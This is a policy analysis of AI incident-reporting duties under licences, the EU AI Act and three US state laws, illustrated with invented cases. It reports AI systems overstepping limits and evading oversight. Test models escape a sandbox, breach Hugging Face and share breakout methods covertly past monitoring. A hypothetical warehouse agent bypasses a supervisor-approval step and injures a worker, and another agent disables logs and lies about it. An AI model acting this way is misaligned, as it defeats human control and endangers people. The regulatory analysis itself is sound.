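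Google's terms for Gemma, which *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) quotes, require anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Later recipients therefore get Google's rules, but this clause doesn't require them to report failures back to Google.

Developers would struggle to enforce either kind of clause. Chae and colleagues point out that American courts are often sceptical of terms that people could reach through a link but never actively accepted. A licence that relies on copyright is weaker still, because copyright requires a human author and may not protect a model's parameters. Some developers also weaken their own policies. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the model cards don't mention it, and most of the models carry an Apache licence that permits what the policy forbids.

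Terms also get lost as models change hands. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that when a model went into an application, the application's licence dropped restrictions from the model's licence in 35.5% of cases. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only seven of 462 permissively licensed items from well-known organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, came with both the licence text and a copyright notice. If organisations with legal departments often fail to attach these, small firms are unlikely to honour a clause that requires them to write reports.

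Meta could still sue a large company whose breach became public. But Meta can't cut off a company's access the way OpenAI did when it suspended FoloToy, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it.

A developer that made reporting compulsory in its licence might also put an exemption under the EU's AI Act at risk. The Act exempts some open-source models from certain documentation duties, including the duty to inform companies that build on them, if the licence lets people use the model freely. The Commission allows proportionate safety restrictions on dangerous uses but doesn't address reporting clauses.

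### The case for reporting beyond the largest developers

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, an October 2026 memo by Matias and Zhang, responds to New York's new law on the largest AI developers. It argues that reporting should not depend on what developers can see, because the developers of open-weight models can't observe most incidents. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain and to include independent reports. They cite research showing that publicly available models running on local machines can drive software that spreads itself from device to device. The victims would probably be the first to notice such an incident.

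Matias and Zhang also object to rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute, because AI agents can do serious damage with smaller models. They would look instead at how independently a system acts, what tools it can use and where people deploy it. *Beyond Training* (2026) identifies a similar gap, since none of the compute-threshold regimes it surveys imposes a duty for running a model. The benefits app shows why deployment matters. Its model has 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but it could help decide whether hundreds of people can pay their rent.

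Matias and Zhang also note that no standards exist for reporting AI incidents or analysing them afterwards. They say reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and researchers have no reliable way to minimise this. New York's law also gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, so the memo recommends making reports cheaper to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest.

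In a memo quoted in Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), New York's governor acknowledged part of the problem, writing that developers "may describe limitations on their knowledge" of incidents involving models that third parties have modified. This is fair to developers, but someone else then has to supply the missing facts. In the benefits case, that would have to be the app maker or the city. An independent body could ask them, but without legal powers it couldn't make them answer.

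### The burden on open development

The main objection to wider reporting is that much open development relies on volunteers. A student who fine-tunes a model has no compliance department, and might not publish it if that meant reporting its failures for years. Tse and colleagues want governance to concentrate on the most capable open-weight models without adding friction for everyone else. Their framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, an open-weight model developer. Z.AI therefore has a commercial interest in light rules, but the concern is still reasonable.

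Requiring the student to report would also produce very little information, because once she has uploaded the model, she can see no more of its use than Meta can see of Llama's.

The objection is much weaker for the app maker. It sells a product, answers the city's complaints and has to investigate errors anyway, so reporting one that affected four hundred applicants would add little work. Exempting it because it downloaded its model would also let firms avoid reporting by switching from a rented model to a downloaded one. I think the duty should depend on what the product does, and the same rule should apply to every company that sells software for deciding benefit claims.

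### What model-sharing sites could do

A model-sharing site could take reports from people who have no contact with the developer. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models and already displays warnings from outside security scanners. The Commission's guidelines treat the person who uploads a model, not the site that hosts it, as its provider, so taking reports would probably be voluntary for the site.

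Suppose the app maker discovers that the lump-sum error comes from the base model, which tends to treat any payment from an employer as regular wages. A reporting system might work as follows:

1. The app maker files a report on the model's page, with an invented payslip that reproduces the mistake.
2. The site asks the model's developer to check the report, and labels it unconfirmed until somebody has.
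3. The site uses the tags that identify a model's base to find derivatives, and alerts their owners.
4. Anyone whose software later downloads the model sees a warning.

For security flaws, Nguyen and colleagues propose that the last step be a warning built into the functions that download models. Many AI programming tools rely on the same few functions for this, so the warning would reach a large share of programmers. Automated tools already do something similar for ordinary software by comparing a project's components with public lists of known flaws and alerting its programmers to any matches.

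The site would miss some users. Uploaders don't always say which model they started from, and a company that saved a copy last year may never download it again. Reports about behaviour are also harder to check than reports about files. A scanner can find suspicious instructions in a pickle file, but somebody has to know the benefit rules to recognise a wrong refusal. Fine-tuning may also have removed the fault from some derivatives, making warnings about them false alarms, and programmers will start to ignore warnings if too many are false.

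Even a well-run site would warn only the companies that download models. A city that bought an app from one of those companies would still depend on that company to pass the warning on.

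## The EU AI Act: separate reporting lines for systems and for models

The EU's AI Act sets separate reporting lines for AI systems and for the models they are built on. From December 2027, a European city that uses a newly launched benefits app will have to tell the app's maker about serious incidents, and the maker will have to tell a national authority. The company that trained the underlying model may already have its own duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The two lines meet only at the Commission, where national authorities send the reports they receive.

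### From the city to the authority

The first reporting line covers AI systems for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit and access to public benefits. It applies to any company that puts such a system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the law with its latest amendments marked. In the benefits case, the app maker is the provider and the city is the deployer.

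Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which is the national body that polices products. Under Article 73, the provider must report the incident to the authority in the country where it happened, normally within 15 days of learning of it. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the deployer takes on the provider's duties under Article 73.

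The Commission set out its reading of these articles in *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*. The Act gave it until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance. The Commission published the draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It is unclear whether it has adopted a final version.

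The draft sets two 24-hour limits. A deployer that must act "immediately" has 24 hours to inform the provider, and a provider that doesn't answer within 24 hours counts as unreachable. Suppose a city official discovers a serious incident on a Friday evening and emails the app maker, which has no weekend staff. By Saturday evening, the city would have to report, investigate and correct the incident itself. It could write the report, but it couldn't examine the instructions and logs that only the app maker holds. A final version could avoid this by counting working days, at least for incidents that don't threaten anyone's life.

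A provider that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. Under the Act, the lower figure applies to small companies.

### What counts as a serious incident

Under the Act, an incident or malfunction involving an AI system counts as serious if it causes any of these, whether directly or indirectly:

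- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is narrower than the OECD's definition of an incident, and it leaves out near misses. The draft guidance narrows it further. The item on fundamental rights does not contain the word "serious", but the Commission would require reports only of breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". The Charter is the EU's bill of rights. The Commission's examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit scorer that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of particular ethnic backgrounds.

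The Commission reasons that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. That concern is fair, but the phrase "large scale" comes from the draft, not the Act, so a court could read the duty more broadly.

The draft defines causes more broadly. It counts a misclassification as a malfunction. Its example is a credit scorer that wrongly flags someone as unreliable, after which a lender refuses the loan. The case of the clerk who accepted the app's result about the resident fits this pattern. But the draft excludes harm from unexpected user errors, so the app maker might try to blame the clerk. It would have a weak case, because it could easily foresee that a clerk with a long queue might trust the computer.

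### How a company becomes the provider

Reporting duties depend heavily on who counts as the provider, and Article 25 can give that role to a company that did not build the system. This happens when a company does one of three things:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system;
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

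A consultancy that sold the benefits app under its own brand would become the provider, even if none of its staff had ever seen the code. (It could agree with the app maker to divide the duties differently.)

The change of purpose matters most for general chatbots. If the city bought an ordinary office assistant and set it up to assess rent applications, the city would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to report to the authority itself, because there would be no separate provider to inform. The assistant's maker would have to cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning the product into a high-risk system.

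Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components. Suppliers must give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. The app maker could use the agreement to ask a model's developer why the model misreads lump sums. The article does not require the app maker to report these errors to the developer.

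Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model can also become the provider of a model, though few will come near the Commission's one-third computing test.

### What the Omnibus changed

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, a set of amendments took effect and postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets two new dates:

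- 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include benefits, hiring and credit;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts.

Lawmakers gave practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise companies.

The Omnibus's explanatory text postpones three sections of the Act, which contain Articles 25 and 26 and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. It doesn't mention Article 73, which contains the duty to report and belongs to another chapter. Article 73 may therefore have technically applied since August 2026, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the classification rules don't apply yet. In practice, the duty to report will probably start when the postponed sections apply.

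Older products may be exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the new date, it can keep selling the same type and model without extra obligations until it significantly changes the design. An app maker that launched in November 2027 might have no duty to report in 2028, while a competitor that launched two months later would have one. The 2024 Act set a final compliance deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, so a benefits app would be exempt until then at most.

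The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group made both. It acts as a market surveillance authority for those systems, so a provider's Article 73 reports about them should go to it. This makes sense because the office already supervises the model.

But the exceptions are wide. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, they include certain listed high-risk uses, AI in products with their own safety laws, and systems for law enforcement, border management, financial institutions and the courts. Deployers outside the developer's group also remain under national supervision. If a developer sold its own high-risk tool to a city and no exception applied, the city would report an incident to a national authority, and the developer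 would report the same incident to the AI Office.

The benefits app's maker and the model's developer are separate companies, so their reports would still go to different places.

### The line for the most capable models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Their developers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The report must include possible corrective measures. Developers have had this duty since August 2025, although the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026.

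The Act doesn't say how long an undue delay is. Companies that sign the Code of Practice accept fixed deadlines in its Commitment 9. The Code's safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted for the Commission, is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. The first report on each line is due within these times of the company becoming aware:

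| Event | Provider of a high-risk system (Article 73) | Developer of a model with systemic risk (Commitment 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, meaning harm to people's shared interests across several EU countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
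| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

A developer must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports cover the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the root cause.

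The developer can't see many of those facts when its model reaches people through other companies. Commitment 9 partly allows for this by requiring developers to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give downstream companies, users and other outsiders clear channels for reporting. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that since August the AI Office has also run its own reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. The app maker could therefore report to the AI Office without involving the developer.

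The Code binds only the developer, though. The app maker can use either channel but doesn't have to. The deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, so they never start if the developer hears nothing.

Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Code does mention near misses in three of its measures. A developer must consider them when it identifies risks, and may have to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model because of one. The AI Office might therefore learn of a near miss eventually, but Commitment 9 sets no deadline for reporting one.

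### The benefits app under both lines

The app would almost certainly be high-risk, because the Act lists systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The app maker might invoke the exception for systems that only do preparatory work, because a clerk makes the decision. But the exception does not cover systems that profile people, and automatically assessing someone's finances is probably profiling.

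Suppose the app goes on sale in January 2028, and in March the city discovers four hundred wrongful refusals. If these amount to a serious incident, the reports would go as follows:

1. The city tells the app maker and the national authority within 24 hours.
2. The app maker reports to the authority within 15 days. If it doesn't yet have all the facts, it can send an incomplete report first.
3. The app maker investigates, assesses the risk and corrects the fault. It must inform the authority before it makes any change that could obscure the cause.
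4. The authority takes appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, informs the bodies that protect fundamental rights, and notifies the Commission.

The app maker could rewrite the form in an afternoon, but under the third step it should first inform the authority and save the old form, the old instructions and the logs.

It is doubtful that the refusals are a serious incident, because a wrongful refusal breaks national benefit rules and the definition requires a breach of EU law. The app recorded the resident's income wrongly, so its maker may have broken the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate. If the error fell mainly on one ethnic group, it might also breach EU discrimination law. The refusals are unlikely to qualify under the item on property, because the draft guidance is about things that someone has damaged or destroyed. The result would be clearer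 if the resident lost her home and ended up in hospital, since that would be serious harm to health and one case would be enough.

Four hundred refusals in one city might well be "large scale". But if twenty cities had twenty refusals each, no city would see enough to identify a serious incident, and only the app maker could add them up.

Other parts of the Act should help. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on how it performs after sale, including data from deployers. The monthly tally of corrected mistakes would be a good way to do this. The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidance on plans for this monitoring, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, and the Commission could include such a tally in the template. Article 26 also sets a lower threshold for reporting than a serious incident. A deployer that has reason to think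 a system puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk must inform the provider and the authority and stop using the system.

The second city should also be better protected than under the standard contracts. Article 20 requires a provider that finds its system in breach of the Act to correct it and, where applicable, to inform the deployers. If the lump-sum error meant the app fell short of the Act's accuracy requirements, the app maker would have to warn every city that used it.

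Much less happens on the model reporting line. If the app runs on a systemic-risk model through Amazon Bedrock, the model's developer sees no prompts or outputs by default, and neither the city nor the app maker has to tell it anything. AWS appears to have no reporting duty on either line, even if its staff read the exchange, because it is neither the system's provider nor its deployer. The developer might first hear of the error from the AI Office, if the national authority's notice named the model and someone in Brussels followed up. If the app instead ran on the downloaded model with 1.7 billion parameters, Article 55 would not apply to anyone.

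### A chatbot outside the high-risk list

Most chatbots are not high-risk systems. Suppose a small firm sells a cooking assistant built on a large developer's model. A user asks how to preserve green beans, and the assistant describes a method that doesn't kill the bacteria that cause botulism. She eats the beans and spends three weeks in hospital.

Her illness meets the definition of a serious incident, because the draft guidance treats a condition that requires hospital care as serious harm to health. But Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and cooking advice isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so the firm doesn't have to report her illness even if she sends it the conversation and her medical records. She doesn't have to report it either, since the Act does not treat people who use AI for private purposes as deployers.

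The model's developer would have to report if it learned that its model was involved. It probably wouldn't find out, because the answer reads like any other recipe and her doctors may never ask where she got the recipe. She could write to the developer herself, but she may not know which model the assistant uses.

From December 2027, the duties for the two products, leaving aside the exemption for older systems, depend on both the use and the model:

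| Product | Who must report on the system line | Who must report on the model line |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits app on a systemic-risk model | The city and the app maker | The developer, if it learns of the incident |
| Benefits app on a small downloaded model | The city and the app maker | Nobody |
| Cooking assistant on a systemic-risk model | Nobody | The developer, if it learns of the incident |
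| Cooking assistant on a small downloaded model | Nobody | Nobody |

Until then, nobody has to report on the benefits app as a system either. Other laws may fill some of the gaps. For example, EU product safety law requires manufacturers to report accidents their products cause, but it isn't settled whether that covers software sold on its own.

The argument for leaving the cooking assistant out is that the Act is meant to spare ordinary software the paperwork required for systems that decide people's benefits or jobs. That justifies not making a small firm test and document a recipe app as if it were a hiring system, but it is a weaker reason to excuse the firm from reporting that a customer nearly died. Such a report would take an employee a few hours and should rarely be necessary.

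### OpenAI's two incidents

The reporting line for models had its first public test in July 2026. On 16 July, the model-sharing site Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that models OpenAI was testing had escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

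No intermediary stood between OpenAI and these models, so OpenAI had every log it needed, but it was still slow to notice the trouble. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, drawing on a talk by two OpenAI employees at a security conference in August, reports that several copies of the model had been using an internal software tool as a message board to share ways to break out. OpenAI's monitoring missed this, and staff discovered it about two months later while investigating an outage caused by unusually heavy model traffic.

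OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. It did not file a formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, an online registry where programmers share software, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent security researchers revealed that incident in September, saying that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged exploit attempts. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI.

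Euractiv also reports that OpenAI filed nothing about a third case, in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised forum, but Hennis says OpenAI's report was about that site. Euractiv's version is more likely to be right because its reporter had been following the filings and speaking to the Commission. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission appears to have published the report, so outsiders have to rely on accounts like these.

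OpenAI seems to read "serious incident" narrowly, as Euractiv suggests. That reading may be correct in the RubyGems case. The definition requires an incident that leads to harm, and a failed attempt by an agent to exploit a flaw is a near miss. If the attempt succeeded, OpenAI would have much more to explain. Either way, a short report from OpenAI would have helped the AI Office judge the case.

### Whether OpenAI owed the first report

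Küsters argues that the Hugging Face breach probably fell outside the Act, so OpenAI may not have had to report it either. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 applies to developers of models already on the market. The model he describes was unreleased and the test was internal. He thinks this gap is built into the law, because companies run their most demanding tests before release. He suggests AI needs something like aviation's independent accident investigators, who cover test flights as well as certified aircraft.

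The breach may also not have been serious enough to meet the Act's definition. Nobody died, and a site for sharing models is probably not critical infrastructure. The Code sets a separate deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition has no category for them.

Others argue that OpenAI did owe the report. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was already on sale in Europe, so its provider had to report serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) also concludes that the breach was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be.

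A second argument is that the harm occurred in the real world, and the research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI did not plan a real-world test, but its models attacked a real company. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the Act can't create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent gets out. But the Act treats real-world testing as something a company does deliberately, with a plan and safeguards, and an escape is an accident.

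The Commission raised a third possibility when it told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. That interpretation would close the gap Küsters describes, but it stretches the term, which usually means supplying a product to someone else. The Commission also said it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said a case-by-case approach did not provide enough legal certainty. He thinks lawmakers should update the Act if the exemption does cover such escapes.

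The argument based on GPT-5.6 Sol is the most persuasive because it relies on the ordinary meaning of the law. But it makes the duty to report depend on which models OpenAI happened to use in that test. If OpenAI had used only unreleased models, Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in, but the AI Office would have had a much weaker claim to a report.

A company may have good reasons to report an incident even if it isn't sure it has to. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and Hennis argues that this lets a developer report a borderline case without seeming to concede fault. By 21 July OpenAI had also told the public about the breach, so it had little left to protect by withholding it from the AI Office.

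### What the Commission has asked since

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked developers of the most advanced models about security, access for outside testers, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The answers about monitoring could show how much developers know about use through other companies. A developer that sells through Bedrock would have to explain what it monitors when it receives no prompts or outputs.

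OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, then received requests of their own. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments, security and safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The first question suggests that reporting had not given the Commission a reliable count.

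A company that ignores a formal request can eventually be fined, so these questions avoid some of the doubt about what counts as a serious incident. The AI Office can ask them only once it knows there is something to ask about. It learned of the RubyGems incident without a formal report from OpenAI, and the public learned of it from independent researchers.

The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. Fines could reach 3% of annual sales. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption. A case on those grounds might end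 without deciding whether OpenAI had to report either the Hugging Face or the RubyGems incident.

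## California, New York and Illinois: duties on the largest developers

California, New York and Illinois have no equivalent of the EU's reporting requirements for AI systems. Their AI incident laws require reports only from developers of very large models. A cloud host, fine-tuner, app maker or city that has not trained such a model does not have to report. The laws also cover only extreme events, so the developer in the benefits case could know about all four hundred wrongful refusals and still not have to report them.

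### Three laws with nearly the same text

California acted first, when its governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and lawmakers then replaced its text with *S. 8828*, which copies most of California's definitions. An earlier version of the RAISE Act had tied safety incidents to death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

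The laws apply to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That is ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Frontier developers of any size must report incidents, but the states can fine only the large ones for failing to report.

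| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has | learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
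| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Reporting starts | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| First yearly summary due | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

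A summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells software to governments, also gives the Illinois fines and start date. Illinois will not require large developers to publish a safety framework and hire independent auditors until 2028.

Two smaller differences are that New York exempts universities doing AI research and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that California's law has neither limit.

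The fines are low for companies of this size. A first fine of $1 million would be less than 0.2% of any large frontier developer's annual revenue, while the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual revenue.

All three states exempt incident reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries. A company that uses the model involved in an incident might therefore wait a year to read about it, and the summary might not identify the model.

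### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and the other two laws use the same four-part definition:

- Someone accesses, modifies or copies a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
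- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

These duties are not limited to the developer's own products. An official analysis of SB 53 for the California Legislature describes incidents that materialise "as a result of the use of their model", which would include use through another company's app. But each part of the definition of an incident leaves out much of what could go wrong in such an app.

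If thieves copy a model's weights from a cloud host's servers, the developer has nothing to report until someone is hurt as a result. Downloading an open-weight model's weights is authorised, so the question is whether a later change to them was. A fine-tuner who removes the safeguards in breach of the licence has arguably modified the weights without authorisation. If someone then died because of the change, the model's developer might have to report it.

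For a catastrophic risk, the laws require the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
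- evaded the control of its developer or user.

If a customer of a chemistry tutoring app used it to make a nerve agent and seriously injured sixty commuters, the developer of the app's model would have to report the incident. The developer would not have to report it if police arrested the customer on his way to the attack, because no one would have been harmed. The developer also would not have to report an attack by a hacker who bought access from an illegal reseller and directed every step himself, even if it caused $2 billion of damage, because the hacker's direction would count as human oversight.

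The rule on deception is the only one that doesn't require harm, but it applies only if the model deceives its developer. If a coding agent inside another company's product switched off that company's logs and then denied it, it would have deceived the app maker rather than its developer. The answer is less clear on Amazon Bedrock, where AWS, not Anthropic, reviews traffic for models such as Claude Fable 5.2. An agent that hid from AWS's reviewers might not have subverted its developer's monitoring. As developers hand monitoring over to cloud hosts and customers, this rule may cover fewer cases.

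### Learning of an incident from the press

The laws don't say how a developer must learn of an incident, so news reports can count. In New York and Illinois, a detailed article that named the model and quoted the app maker's logs could well support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. The developer would then have 72 hours to report it. An anonymous social media post probably wouldn't be enough.

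California's law is less clear because it doesn't define "discovering". A developer could argue that it has discovered an incident only when its own staff have confirmed it. If the model runs on a host that withholds prompts and outputs, confirmation could take weeks or never happen. New York's wording is better on this point because a developer can't postpone the deadline by delaying its own decision about what happened.

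Unlike the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, none of the three laws expressly requires developers to look for incidents in the news. Large developers must publish a framework that includes how they identify critical safety incidents, and the states can fine them for not following it. A developer could promise in its framework to follow up press reports and customer complaints, or it could rely on its own logs.

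New York tries to make reporting less daunting by letting a large developer assert, under S. 8828, that another person or company may be responsible for the harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, explain that a company can use its report to separate what it controlled from what third parties did. This is useful when the incident happened in someone else's product, though the state may then receive only the developer's account.

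### Hosts, fine-tuners and app makers

A cloud host that is also a frontier developer has to report only incidents involving its own frontier models. If Google met the threshold with Gemini, for example, it would have to report a loss of control of Gemini, but not of Claude running on Google's cloud, even if Google's engineers found out before Anthropic did.

Fine-tuners are nearly all exempt. The laws count computing used for fine-tuning as well as for the original training, but California and New York require the company itself to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The benefits app's maker, which fine-tuned a small downloaded model on 200,000 decisions, would fall short by a factor of about 16 million. The company that trained the small model would fall short too, by a factor of about 270, so nobody would have to report on that version of the app. (California and Illinois encourage frontier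 developers to report incidents involving their smaller models, but don't require it.)

Lawmakers deliberately left out app makers and deployers. When SB 53 passed, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, noted that, unlike other bills, it targeted developers instead of the businesses that use AI with their customers.

### Reports from the public

Each state must set up a channel through which frontier developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. A report needs four things:

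- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short, plain description;
- whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

An app maker, a city or an injured person could presumably use this channel. But the second item would be hard to provide for someone who doesn't know which model was in the product, let alone whether it evaded anyone's control. Under the state laws, officials must review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public.

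Writing to the developer might achieve more. A frontier developer must publish a way for people to contact it when it releases a new model. In New York and Illinois, a developer that received a message with enough evidence would have 72 hours to report the incident, and officials would then have to review its report. This works only if the person writing can find out which developer to contact.

### The benefits app in an American city

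Suppose the city is in California, the app runs on a frontier model, and the lump-sum error leads to four hundred wrongful refusals. Nobody has stolen the model's weights or lost control of it, and the model has not deceived its developer. The error isn't a catastrophic risk either, because the refusals would each have to cost more than $2.5 million to reach the $1 billion threshold, and misreading an income form is not one of the three kinds of conduct on the list.

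The developer therefore does not have to report the error, even if the city sends it every file. The same is true in New York and Illinois. None of the three states would require a report even if the resident lost her home and ended up in hospital, because a wrong answer, not a loss of control, would have caused her injury. In the EU, under the rules due in December 2027, her hospital stay alone could make the error a serious incident.

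Other state laws may require a city to explain its decisions or hear appeals. Those laws could help the resident, but neither the developer nor a second city would learn from an appeal that the app has a fault.

### An agent that injures someone

In another invented case, a small firm sells an AI agent that runs warehouse conveyor belts, using a large developer's model through Bedrock. The firm has told the agent never to restart a stopped belt without a supervisor's approval. A worker stops a belt to clear a jam. The agent is behind on its deliveries, so it finds an old maintenance command that bypasses the approval step and restarts the belt, which breaks the worker's hand.

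This is probably a critical safety incident, because one injury is enough when a loss of control causes it. SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, and the developer might argue that the fault was the firm's failure to remove the old command. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk mentions a model that evades the control of its "frontier developer or user", so lawmakers evidently had the user's control in mind too. If the agent had been allowed to restart belts and had misread a camera image, the injury would look more like an ordinary malfunction, and the developer probably wouldn't have to report it.

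The warehouse learns of the injury immediately. Workplace safety law may require it to report a serious injury, but the report doesn't have to mention an AI model. The app maker can find the maintenance command in its logs within a day or two. AWS processed the requests and may still have them. But the three AI laws place the duty to report on the developer alone, which by default receives no prompts or outputs from Bedrock.

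If the app maker emails its logs to the developer, the deadlines begin. If the same agent is running in other warehouses, the developer might also conclude that more workers are in imminent danger, and would then have to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. But neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's standard terms require the app maker to send that email, and the app maker may fear that the developer will suspend its account if it does. Whether the state learns of a loss of control therefore depends on a small firm volunteering the information.

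### Why lawmakers chose the developers

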